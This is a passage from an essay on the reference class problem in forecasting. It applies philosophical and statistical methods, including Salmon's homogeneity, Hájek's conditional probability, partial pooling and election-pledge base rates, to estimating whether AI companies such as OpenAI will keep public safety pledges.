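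The rule also fails when two classes overlap and neither is narrower. Suppose 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live for at least twelve years, and dachshunds are small boarhounds whose lifespans nobody has recorded. Reichenbach advised making no judgement about Flint, a dachshund. Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that Flint's probability of living that long is between 40% and 60%. A forecaster could apply Thorn's approach to the roadmap, using the Seoul rate and OpenAI's own score to estimate a probability between 63% and 83%.

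That range can be wrong, because cases that belong to both classes can have a higher or lower rate than either class. The forum's members scored 74% on the White House pledges and the Seoul signatories published in 63% of cases, yet the companies in both groups published every time. The two rates measure different things, but the result also has a plausible explanation. Big companies have the staff to write documents, and documents are easier to deliver than most promises, so the two advantages may add up, though they could also cancel out. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) describes the same difficulty in medicine. A doctor may know how well each of two drugs works alone, but without knowing how they interact, the doctor can't tell whether a patient who takes both will get the sum of the effects, no effect, or harm.

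Henry Kyburg tried to repair the rule for small classes by expressing each rate as a range and letting a narrower class override a broader one only if their ranges conflict. In Thorn's example, 25% of Californians have a university degree, while the rate among southern Californians is known only to lie between 10% and 40%. That range includes 25%, so the 25% still applies to someone from southern California. The same reasoning applies to the record of three companies out of three. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with any long-run rate from about 29% to 100%, which includes 54%, the rate for all thirteen companies that still had a framework to write when they signed at Seoul. If a forecaster took the 54% as firm, which she should not do with only thirteen companies, she would keep it under Kyburg's rule and ignore the perfect record of the three. Thorn shows that Kyburg's rule sometimes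 keeps a broad rate when it should not, but the rule does at least prevent a handful of cases from overriding all the other evidence.

Finally, people can construct a reference class to get the answer they want. Thorn's example is the class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost no dog in it reaches twelve, but that is no evidence about whether Flint will. A critic might make a less obvious version of this mistake by comparing OpenAI's roadmap with "promises by companies that later retreated from safety", and a company might do so by comparing it with "promises by responsible developers". Both phrases partly select cases by how they turned out.

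### Classes that nothing relevant divides

Salmon's own proposal begins with a man called John Smith and the chance that he will be alive in ten years. His age, sex, health and occupation matter, and the last digit of his car's number plate does not. Salmon calls a property $C$ statistically relevant to an outcome $B$ within a class $A$ if it changes the rate:

$$P(B \mid A \text{ and } C) \neq P(B \mid A).$$

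A class is homogeneous if no property, other than one that reveals the outcome, divides it into groups with different rates. Salmon's rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. A forecaster should therefore split a class if the split changes the rate and otherwise leave it whole, because an irrelevant split leaves less data to estimate the rate from. For John Smith, a 42-year-old American steeplejack with advanced lung cancer, the class should include all such steeplejacks, whatever their eye colour.

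Salmon's approach improves on Reichenbach's because it gives a reason to stop narrowing the reference class, but it is hard to tell which properties are relevant. Forum membership seems to be, since all six members published after Seoul and only four of the other ten companies did. But alphabetical position would pass the same test, since six of the first eight Seoul signatories (Amazon to Meta) published and only four of the last eight (Microsoft to Zhipu) did. Salmon defined relevance for infinite sequences, in which accidental differences disappear, whereas almost any way of splitting sixteen companies produces groups with different publication rates.

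If membership had nothing to do with publishing, the chance that all six members would be among the ten publishers is $210/8008$, or 2.6%, so luck is a poor explanation. But if we remove the three companies that had already published, the chance that the remaining three members would all be among the remaining seven publishers is $210/1716$, or 12%, which is much less striking. Membership is a better guide than the alphabet mainly because it is easy to see how a large staff and an industry body would help a company to write a framework. The forecaster has to make that judgement about causes herself.

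Salmon admitted that his rule does not always give a single answer. He imagined draws from an urn in which a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are red, with no further pattern in either series. The second draw belongs to both of these homogeneous classes, which have different rates. Because two is the only even prime, there is no series of draws in both classes from which to calculate a third rate.

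Salmon also distinguished classes that nothing can divide from classes that people do not know how to divide, or that would be too much trouble to divide. A precise enough measurement of how someone tosses a coin might predict the result, but nobody takes that measurement, so coin tosses are homogeneous for practical purposes. In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes* (Salmon, 1977), he took on the harder task of defining a class that nobody could divide "even in principle", whatever they knew. One of his examples is a town whose newspaper reports each fatal accident the next day. Someone with back issues could sort past days into those with an accident and those without, but only by using reports printed afterwards. Salmon wanted to exclude properties like this, and forecasters have a practical reason to exclude them too, because the later reports are not available when they make the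 forecast.

Corporate promises do not meet Salmon's strict standard, though radioactive decay may. An OpenAI employee who has seen a finished draft of the roadmap can put the pledge in a class with a much higher base rate than an outsider can, and one who knows that the lawyers have blocked the roadmap can put it in a class with a much lower rate. A class of pledges is homogeneous only relative to what a forecaster knows, so two careful people with different information can follow Salmon's rule and get different answers.

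### Probability with a condition attached

The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks that part of the problem comes from treating "the probability that OpenAI publishes its roadmap" as a property of the event alone. He argues that a probability is always the probability of one thing given another. Textbooks usually define conditional probability in terms of unconditional probabilities, as $P(A \mid B) = P(A \text{ and } B)/P(B)$, but Hájek takes conditional probability as basic.

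On this view, the four rates at the start of this section do not contradict one another. The chance of success can be 83% given one description of a pledge and 63% given another, just as a car can be travelling at 70 miles an hour relative to the road and 10 relative to the lorry it is overtaking. Hájek calls the search for the one true class the metaphysical reference class problem. Treating probabilities as conditional removes this problem, because no single class then has to be the true one.

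But a forecaster still has to decide which condition to use, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains. The forecaster might use everything she knows about OpenAI, the accord and the month of December. No past case shares all of those features, so no frequency exists for that condition. Devanesan makes the same point about patients.

Hájek argues that other views of probability face versions of the reference class problem too, although people often treat it as a reason to give up the frequency view. On the classical view, the probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, as with the cube factory. Propensity theorists have to choose how to describe the physical situation that has the tendency. Salmon had already remarked that everything he wrote about choosing a class applies to specifying this situation. For example, "OpenAI facing a deadline" and "OpenAI facing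 a deadline soon after a watchdog's complaint" may have different tendencies. Including every detail of the moment brings back the single-case propensity, which nobody can measure.

The logical view, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed, treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. The choice of evidence replaces the choice of reference class, and different choices give different degrees of support. Carnap's answer was to use all the relevant evidence available. As Salmon points out, that is a rule for applying the logic, not part of the logic, and it closely resembles his own rule that forecasters should make every relevant split they can.

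Forecasts of pledges depend on the remaining reading of probability, as a degree of belief. Jonathan Fuller proposed treating a patient's risk as the doctor's degree of belief, to avoid the puzzles about individual propensities. Devanesan replies, following Hájek, that the problem then arises for beliefs instead. It doesn't arise if beliefs only have to be consistent, but such beliefs can take almost any value and are useless as a guide. If a person's beliefs also have to respect known frequencies, she needs to know which frequencies to use. For example, a woman may belong to a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack within ten years, and also be a smoker and an athlete.

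Devanesan writes that no degree of belief is rational without evidence about how such factors interact. That seems too strong for forecasting, where declining to give a number usually means that somebody else's guess gets used. He softens the claim himself by allowing that people form reasonably accurate beliefs about single cases all the time, since otherwise they could not safely leave the house. His argument does show that a forecaster who says "80%, in my judgement" should still explain which past cases persuaded her.

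### Many forecasts and one forecast

Statistics can help more when people make many forecasts. Hospitals predict readmissions for thousands of patients, and two models may fit the records equally well but disagree about many individuals. Roth and Tolbert show that such a disagreement can always be resolved, because the cases on which the models disagree form a reference class, and the outcomes in that class are evidence against at least one of the models.

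Suppose two models forecast whether 2,000 pledges will be kept, and give similar answers on 1,600 of them. On the other 400, model A always gives the higher probability, averaging 80% against model B's 50%. By the deadlines, 220 of those 400 pledges (55%) have been kept. Model A's forecasts were 25 points too high on average, so its owner lowers each of the 400 by 25 points. (If a forecast would fall below zero, she sets it to zero, which can only reduce the error further.) This lowers the mean squared error on the 400 by at least $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, and model A's Brier score over all 2,000 pledges by at least a fifth of that, or 0.0125.

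The general argument has the same steps. A difference is large if it exceeds some small number $\epsilon$, and we suppose the models have a large difference on at least a share $\epsilon$ of cases.

1. Divide these cases into those where A is higher and those where B is higher. One of the two groups must contain at least $\epsilon/2$ of all cases.
2. In that group, the models' average forecasts differ by more than $\epsilon$. The true rate is a single number, so it must be more than $\epsilon/2$ away from at least one of the averages.
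3. Correct the model that is off. Its Brier score falls by an amount of the order of $\epsilon^3$.
4. Look for disagreements again. A Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process ends after a number of rounds of the order of $1/\epsilon^3$.

The models end up agreeing to within $\epsilon$ on all but a share $\epsilon$ of cases, and neither is less accurate than before. Their owners did not have to agree in advance on the right reference classes, because the classes to check came from their disagreements.

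The method needs a lot of data. Roth and Tolbert estimate that, ignoring constant factors, about 34,000 cases would be enough for two fairly good models to agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases. That is a modest number for a hospital system or an insurer. The same formula gives agreement to within about 17 points on 83% of cases for the 480 White House scores, and to within about 45 points on 55% of cases for the sixteen Seoul outcomes, which is hardly agreement. Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging population, and the companies watch one another and revise their policies several times a year.

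The method can't be applied to a single forecast, since one outcome cannot refute either 53% or 83%. Roth and Tolbert accept this and claim to have solved the problem only for large numbers of forecasts. A team that forecasts hundreds of AI policy questions could still use a simple version of the idea. If one member relies on each company's record and another on the type of pledge, they can pick out the questions on which the first gave much higher odds, wait for the outcomes, and see whose forecasts were closer.

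### How often other promises are kept

The AI record is short, so a forecaster may want to know how often people keep public promises in other fields. Political scientists have the largest collection of cases. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, studied more than 20,000 promises from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They counted a statement as a pledge only if evidence could show whether it had been fulfilled, which excluded statements such as "We support fair treatment for all".

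An earlier manuscript of the article, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), covers slightly fewer campaigns and gives detailed counts. Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%. The rate was 86% in Britain, where one party governed alone throughout the period studied, and lower in most countries where coalitions are the norm. Rates for individual parties vary even more. *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges* reports that the British Conservatives kept more than 90% of their pledges between 1987 and 1992, while Austria's Freedom Party saw only 24% of its pledges enacted after it entered government following the 1999 election.

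These verdicts are more reliable than the scores for AI companies. Seven researchers separately judged 40 pledges as fully, partly or not fulfilled, and pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on average. The two people who scored the White House pledges agreed 75.6% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the seven all worked from the same file of evidence. But the political scientists had also excluded promises too vague to test, and the White House pledges include many of those.

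Success in these studies usually means that a government kept a promise at least in part. According to Policy Options (2025), Canadian federal governments since 1993 have kept an average of 70% of their promises at least partly and 56% fully. The rate can vary widely even under one prime minister. Justin Trudeau's first government kept more than 92% of its promises at least partly, his second about 52% and his third 76%. Trudeau called an early election less than two years into the second term, which left little time to deliver. Using his first term as the reference class for his second would have produced a forecast that was far too high.

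The date of the count also matters. A year after the 2025 election, Université Laval (2026) reported that Mark Carney's government had kept 42 of its 440 promises at least partly and broken 12. The other 386 were in progress or pending. The government had therefore kept 9.5% of all its promises, or 78% of those already kept or broken, and neither figure is a good estimate of the share it will eventually keep. Counting AI pledges before their deadlines creates the same problem.

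Promises between governments have a long record too. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether the leaders of seven large democracies keep the commitments they make at each summit. *G7 France* (2026), a guide to that year's summit, puts average compliance at 78% overall, 83% for energy and 74% for digital commitments. The digital figure seems inconsistent with the guide's own list of yearly scores, where the two lowest are 72% and 75% and several are above 90%.

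These percentages are rescaled average scores, not shares of promises kept. The group gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for none, then converts the average score $s$ into a percentage with the formula $50(s+1)$. A result of 75% could therefore mean full compliance in three quarters of cases and none in the rest, or full compliance in half and partial compliance in the other half. The second pattern would count as 100% under the "at least partly" rule for election pledges and as 50% under a rule that counts only full compliance.

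The group also scores only some of the promises, such as 20 priority commitments out of 148 in its *Interim Compliance Report on the 2025 Kananaskis Summit*. By 28 December 2025 the members had reached 75% compliance on these, 13 points below the score at the same stage after the previous summit, in Apulia (*G7 France*). The Apulia score later rose to a final 92%, according to Clean50's *Climate Diplomacy in an Age of Crisis* (2025). Leaders and officials presumably put more work into priorities than into the other commitments, so the rate for all 148 may well be lower.

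Companies' promises are closer to the AI case. After the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that its members had to follow. In the best-known study of the programme, published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of member firms with those of other chemical firms, adjusting for size and type of business. The members did not improve faster than the others, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of explicit penalties, which let firms benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The study tested whether firms that promised did better than firms that didn't, which is a harder test than whether they kept their promises. It did not count kept promises, so its result is not a base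 rate.

| Promises | Sample | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election pledges by governing parties, 12 countries | 8,547 pledges | At least partly fulfilled | 59% |
| Election pledges by Canadian federal governments since 1993 | All recorded promises | At least partly kept | 70% |
| The same | The same | Fully kept | 56% |
| G7 summit commitments | Selected priorities | Average score, with half credit for partial compliance | 78% |
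| Responsible Care | Member and non-member chemical firms | Faster cuts in emissions than non-members | No |

### Promises that ask for little

A high rate of kept promises can mean that people work hard to do what they said, or that they mostly promise what they were going to do anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the second argument about treaties in 1996. Legal scholars had observed that states comply with most treaties, usually without any threat of punishment, and some had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states choose which treaties to sign. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty needs no enforcement because states gain little by breaking it, but under a deep one each state may gain by cheating while the others comply. If most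 treaties are shallow, the overall compliance rate will be high but will be a poor guide to compliance with demanding treaties.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. If 80% of promises are shallow and promisers keep 95% of those, but keep only 30% of the deep ones, the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.82.$$

A forecaster who applied 82% to a deep promise would be too high by 52 points.

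Downs and his co-authors were criticising what they called the managerial school, especially the work of Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. The Chayeses agreed that states sign treaties that suit them, but did not think this made compliance trivial. They argued that negotiations change what governments see as their interests, and that officials then follow the rules out of habit and a sense of obligation. They attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, and changes that take longer than planned, so they recommended clearer rules, better reporting and practical help, and thought punishment was rarely needed.

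How often parties keep election pledges depends partly on what they promise. The 2016 manuscript covers 8,547 pledges by governing parties. Parties at least partly fulfilled 89% of the 755 pledges to keep things as they were, compared with 56% (4,373) of the 7,792 pledges to change something. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since 45% of the pledges by German opposition parties were at least partly fulfilled even though those parties were not in government. Parties may also be less likely to keep more important promises. The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises?* describes a study of the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto in which the promises that voters cared about most were less likely to be kept. The party kept a pledge to give parents access to maps of school buildings, but not its pledge to cut net migration.

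Parties also make promises that are hard to keep. They fulfil a smaller share of their promises when they govern in coalitions and a larger share when the economy grows. Thomson and colleagues reason that if parties promised only what was easy, those expecting to govern in a coalition or a weak economy would promise less, and the rates would be equal. The Republican Party, for example, has regularly promised a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, which needs majorities it has little prospect of winning. Parties make such promises to please supporters or to have something to bargain with.

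Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, found causes of failure similar to those the Chayeses describe. Across twelve democracies and more than four decades, governing parties in countries with more globalised economies kept a smaller share of their promises, partly because trade rules and mobile investors left them less room to act. Voters still punished them, and in an American survey experiment, people marked down a politician who broke a promise even when they had read about the international constraints that made it hard to keep. Parties have responded by writing vaguer programmes, since breaking a vague promise loses them fewer votes. If AI companies also make their pledges vaguer, the share they visibly break could fall without any change in their conduct.

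How much shallow promises matter depends on what the forecaster wants to know. King and Lenox asked whether promises change behaviour, and for that question shallow promises are a serious problem. A forecaster who only wants to know whether the roadmap will appear does not need to know why it appears. A base rate drawn mostly from easy promises is a good guide to whether another easy promise will be kept, but it should not be used for a hard one.

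The roadmap pledge looks fairly easy to keep. Writing a roadmap takes little work for a company of OpenAI's size, the text gives a date, and a one-page post would satisfy the resolution criteria set out earlier. Downs and the Chayeses would both expect a high chance of success, for different reasons. If the forecaster borrows a rate from elections, she should start with one for promises fully kept, such as Canada's 56%, because her criteria give no credit for a partial roadmap. She then has reasons to go higher, since publishing a web page doesn't require a parliament's consent or a growing economy, as many election pledges do. The short deadline is a reason for caution, because OpenAI has three months to deliver while governments have years.

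A promise to pause development is deep in the sense Downs and his co-authors meant, because each company gains by continuing while its rivals stop, and nobody punishes a company that does. The Chayeses' explanation also fits, because two of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy, inconclusive tests and requirements too demanding for one company, are problems of wording and capacity. The two schools would recommend different remedies, but neither explanation justifies applying the 59% from elections or the 78% from summits to a pause.

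## When a reference class is stable enough to use

A forecaster can calculate a base rate from almost any reference class, but the rate is more useful if the class is stable. A class is stable if its base rate changes little when she splits it, extends it or moves it in time in reasonable ways. For example, an insurer calculating the rate of car theft on one street last year will get much the same rate if he leaves out the red cars, adds the next street or uses the year before. The base rate for the Seoul pledge varied more, from 63% for all sixteen signatories to 54% for the thirteen that still had a framework to write and 100% for the three of those thirteen that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

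Statisticians have a stricter idea that explains when a base rate is a good guide. Cases are exchangeable if their order and labels carry no information about their outcomes. Suppose a forecaster is about to look up three pledges. Write $X_i = 1$ if the company kept pledge $i$ and 0 if it did not. If she regards the pledges as exchangeable, she thinks two kept and one broken equally likely in any order:

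$$P(1,1,0) = P(1,0,1) = P(0,1,1),$$

and likewise for every other mix and for longer lists. Knowing which company made which pledge would not help her.

De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of yes/no cases as exchangeable must forecast as if all of them shared one unknown rate. As they see more cases, their forecast moves towards the observed share, unless they ruled that share out at the start. This is why past frequencies can guide forecasts of new cases.

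Pledges are never exactly exchangeable, but they are close enough for a base rate to be useful when they meet five conditions. A forecaster can test each condition. No official thresholds exist, so the cut-offs below are rules of thumb.

### Enough independent cases

With $n$ independent cases and a base rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a rate near 50%, that is 20 percentage points with 24 cases, 10 with 96 and 5 with 384. A reference class is stable enough to use if the forecaster would make the same decision at both ends of the margin. The Seoul result of ten publishers out of sixteen is compatible with a long-run rate from about 39% to 82%. It is strong evidence against a forecast of 10%, but it can't distinguish 50% from 80%.

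She also has to check that the cases are independent. The 480 White House scores are not, because they come from only sixteen companies and thirty indicators. A company that publishes a lot tends to score well on everything, and nearly every company gets the point on an easy indicator. The larger these two effects are, the less information the 480 scores provide.

A score can differ from the overall mean of 0.533 because of the company $c_i$, because of the type of promise $d_j$, or for reasons peculiar to that pairing $e_{ij}$:

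$$y_{ij} = 0.533 + c_i + d_j + e_{ij}.$$

Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 19.5 points between companies, and of 4.9 companies out of 16 (about 30.5 points) between indicators. Both figures slightly overstate the real differences, because an average of 30 or 16 scores still contains some of the leftover variation. They did not split the variance themselves. The calculation here is a new one from their grid of all 480 scores, which gives a leftover variance of 0.137:

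$$\text{company: } 0.195^2 - \frac{0.137}{30} \approx 0.033 \qquad \text{type of promise: } 0.305^2 - \frac{0.137}{16} \approx 0.084$$

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which company promised | 0.033 | 13% |
| What it promised | 0.084 | 33% |
| Everything else | 0.137 | 54% |

(The grid gives Adobe 11 points, Palantir 14 and Scale AI 12, where the company table earlier has 15, 11 and 11. The grid's figures are the ones to use, because they reproduce the published standard deviation and the others don't; the total is 256 either way. The grid also gives Palantir all three points for protecting model weights, while the paper's text gives it none, which explains why the paper has two averages for that pledge. Removing those three points barely changes the results here.)

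The uncertainty in the overall mean depends on how many companies and how many types of promise there are, as well as on the number of scores:

$$\frac{0.033}{16} + \frac{0.084}{30} + \frac{0.137}{480} \approx 0.0052.$$

A single independent score would have a variance of $0.533 \times 0.467 \approx 0.249$, and $0.249/0.0052 \approx 48$, so the 480 scores estimate the overall mean about as precisely as 48 independent ones would. The margin of error is 14 points, compared with 4.5 if all 480 scores were treated as independent. Scoring more companies on the same thirty indicators would reduce the standard error, but not below about 5 points.

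### No known split that changes the rate much

To test for splits, a forecaster lists a few features that a well-informed person would ask about, such as who promised, what they promised and whether anybody was checking. She splits the class by each feature and compares the rates. A gap of more than about ten percentage points that is too large to be due to chance means the class mixes different kinds of cases. She has to write the list before looking at the outcomes, because in a small class some irrelevant split will always appear to work, as alphabetical order did for the Seoul signatories.

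In the White House scores, the type of promise accounts for about 2.5 times as much variance as the company. Part of that difference comes from the pledge to mark AI-made audio and images, where half the companies got their points by default, but the ratio is still about 2 without that pledge's four indicators. On this evidence, a forecaster should consider what a company promised before considering how trustworthy the company is.

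Companies' average scores varied widely by pledge. They earned 64% of the points for public reporting, 35% for red-teaming and 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Results also varied within a single pledge, with 56% of the companies sharing information with other companies but only 12.5% sharing it with the government.

The averages also differ by signing date, at 69.0% for companies that signed in July 2023 and 44.6% for those that signed that September. But the July group is almost identical to the Frontier Model Forum's membership, so this is mostly the same gap as the one between forum members and non-members. A forecaster who raised her estimate for OpenAI once for signing early and again for belonging to the forum would be counting the same evidence twice.

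The 53% average is therefore too unstable to use as a base rate for OpenAI's roadmap. The 64% figure for public reporting is more relevant but also unstable, because all sixteen companies had reported their models' capabilities and only five had reported safety evaluations. A roadmap for safety controls covers the same subject as the safety evaluations but is easy to write, like the capability reports.

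### No drift and no break in time

A base rate can change gradually as habits change, or suddenly when somebody changes the rules. There are usually too few AI pledges to detect a gradual change by comparing the earlier half of the cases with the later half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 63% to 90%, a forecaster would need almost 40 cases in each half. She will usually do better to find out whether and when anyone changed the penalty, the checking or the deadline.

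California did so with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law's text, available as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer that publishes no framework, or fails to follow its own, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

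SB 53 now requires the developers it covers to publish a framework, so the 63% figure from Seoul reflects earlier conditions for them. It may still be the better guide to companies below the law's thresholds.

The law has less effect on whether a demanding promise stays in place. Each company writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking a promise. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. It defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. SB 53 therefore probably raised the share of large developers that publish a framework but not the share that bind themselves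 to strict safeguards, which gives forecasters a reason to adjust only the first rate upwards.

The reference class may break again. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control when it did not. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the state wins, companies will learn that older and broader laws can also make a public assurance costly. SB 53 itself may change. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI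 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law also requires a state department to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions that determine which developers it covers.

OpenAI promised the White House a roadmap, which SB 53 does not require. But the law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. That may lead OpenAI's lawyers to prefer a short, vague roadmap, but it gives the company little reason not to publish one.

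### One definition of success

A base rate means little if "kept" meant different things in different cases. A forecaster can test for this by rescoring a sample of the old cases under the new question's resolution criteria. If the rate moves by more than about ten percentage points, the forecaster should use the new scores. The Seoul pledge fails this test badly because its rate ranges from 38% to 75%, depending on what counts as keeping it.

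Definitions can differ even when the promises look identical. The companies that signed the White House pledges in July 2023 made promises about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". For those that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A new model that beat its developer's earlier models but trailed those of its rivals was therefore covered only by the September wording. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring every company on its flagship model.

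The scoring could not give every company the same amount of time. It stopped on 31 December 2024, seventeen months after the first companies signed but only five months after Apple did, so Apple's 13% may partly reflect its late start. Leaving Apple out raises the average from 53% to 56%, so the unequal time has little effect on the overall rate, but it makes Apple's score a poor guide to how well Apple keeps its pledges.

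Companies and outside researchers also define a kept pledge differently. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers credited only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but the researchers gave it no credit because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. A base rate built from companies' own progress reports would be higher than one built from outside scores, so a reference class should not mix the two.

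### No case that changes the next one

When one case influences the next, the probability a forecaster is trying to estimate can change with each case she observes, a problem Gilboa and colleagues described for wars. Collecting more cases may not make the observed frequency settle on a stable value.

Two claims about things that did not happen illustrate why independence matters. "If I were to drop this glass, it would break" is easy to check, because people have dropped many practically identical glasses and one breakage doesn't affect the next. "Had Hitler crossed the channel, he would have won the war" can't be checked this way, because no two wars are alike and each one helps shape later ones.

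Some invented numbers show what this does to a base rate for pledges to pause AI development. Suppose six companies have each promised to pause and decide one after another whether to keep the promise. Each has a 90% chance of keeping it as long as no rival has dropped out, and a 40% chance once somebody has. The chance that the third company keeps its promise is

$$0.9^2 \times 0.9 + (1 - 0.9^2) \times 0.4 \approx 0.81,$$

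and the average over all six is 79%. A historian who studied hundreds of such rounds would find a base rate of 79%, measured very precisely, although no company ever faced a 79% chance. A forecaster would do far better to look at whether anyone had dropped out yet.

The test for each pair of cases is whether a different outcome in the first would have changed the decision in the second. The best evidence is what the companies themselves have said. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI and Google, as already described, have also left themselves room to respond to rivals. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

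Their reasoning suggests another explanation, that the retreats have a common cause. The companies all depend on investors and computing suppliers who want returns, and might all have relaxed their pledges under that pressure even if none had noticed the others. The two explanations have much the same implication for a forecaster, because under either one, a company's retreat lowers the probability that the others will keep their pledges. The difference matters more to anyone who wants to prevent the next retreat, because persuading one company to hold firm protects several pledges if companies copy one another, but only one if they share a cause.

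Dates alone can't show whether companies influenced each other's decisions. The Seoul frameworks clustered in February 2025, for example, probably because of the deadline and not imitation. Publishing a roadmap doesn't make a company lose ground to its rivals, so the influence between companies is probably weak enough for a base rate to be usable. With pause pledges, that influence is probably too strong.

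### Narrow classes, broad classes and a compromise

Narrowing a reference class makes it more relevant but leaves fewer cases. If a company has kept two of its three pledges, its rate of 67% has a standard error of about 27 points, which makes it nearly worthless alone. The rate for all companies, 53%, is based on far more cases, but this company may not be average.

In the White House scores, the variance between companies is 0.033, which is a forecaster's expected squared error if she uses the overall mean for a company she knows nothing about. If she uses the company's own record on $n$ assorted promises, her expected squared error is $(0.084 + 0.137)/n$. The two errors are equal when $n$ is between six and seven, so she should lean towards the broad class when she has six or fewer promises and towards the company's record when she has more.

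She doesn't have to pick one. Partial pooling combines them:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{k\,m + s}{k + n}.$$

Here $m$ is the rate in the broad class, $s$ is the number of successes among the $n$ cases in the narrow class, and $k$ is the number of cases that the broad rate counts for. The break-even number of six or seven is the natural choice for $k$. With $m = 0.53$, $k = 6$ and two pledges kept out of three,

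$$\frac{6 \times 0.53 + 2}{6 + 3} \approx 0.58.$$

A company that had kept twenty out of thirty pledges would also have kept two thirds, but its estimate would be 0.64 because the longer record deserves more weight. If the forecaster is unsure about $k$, she can try other values. For the record of two out of three, $k = 2$ gives 0.61 and $k = 20$ gives 0.55, a difference of only six percentage points.

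The formula also helps with the small classes that troubled Reichenbach and Kyburg. For Forum members that still had a framework to write when they signed at Seoul, the narrow class (three out of three) gives 100% and the broad one gives 54%. Partial pooling with $k = 6$ gives 0.69. (The value of $k$ comes from a different set of pledges, so the second decimal place means nothing.)

The same calculation for a type of promise, rather than a company, gives $k = (0.033 + 0.137)/0.084 \approx 2$. Three companies' results on one type of promise should therefore get about as much weight as ten results from a single company on assorted promises. This is a reason to start the estimate for the roadmap from the Seoul record rather than from OpenAI's overall score of 83%.

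Partial pooling corrects only for a shortage of cases. If the broad rate comes from before a change in the law, or from scorers who defined success differently, the formula will pull the estimate towards the wrong number. A forecaster can limit this error by giving an out-of-date rate a small $k$. Suppose SB 53 had required five developers to publish a framework by now, and all five had done so. Counting the old 63% as four cases gives $(4 \times 0.63 + 5)/9 \approx 0.84$, and the old rate affects the estimate less as new cases arrive.

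### Events with no reference class

Some events may have no similar past cases to pool. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this about human extinction caused by AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: point to past cases, derive the number from a trusted theory, or ask people to rely on the forecaster's judgement.

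Some writers think no past case is similar enough to help estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these bears on either question. Theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate. No comparable model exists for AI.

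That leaves judgement, which a track record could in principle support. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary track records can't reveal skill at rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster overstates every risk below 1%, some by a factor of 10,000, yet the difference between the two forecasters' expected Brier scores is so small that detecting it reliably would take around a trillion forecasts.

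A related argument concerns evidence in general. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds after seeing some evidence are her odds beforehand, multiplied by how much better one theory predicted that evidence than the other did:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{theory A})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{theory B})}.$$

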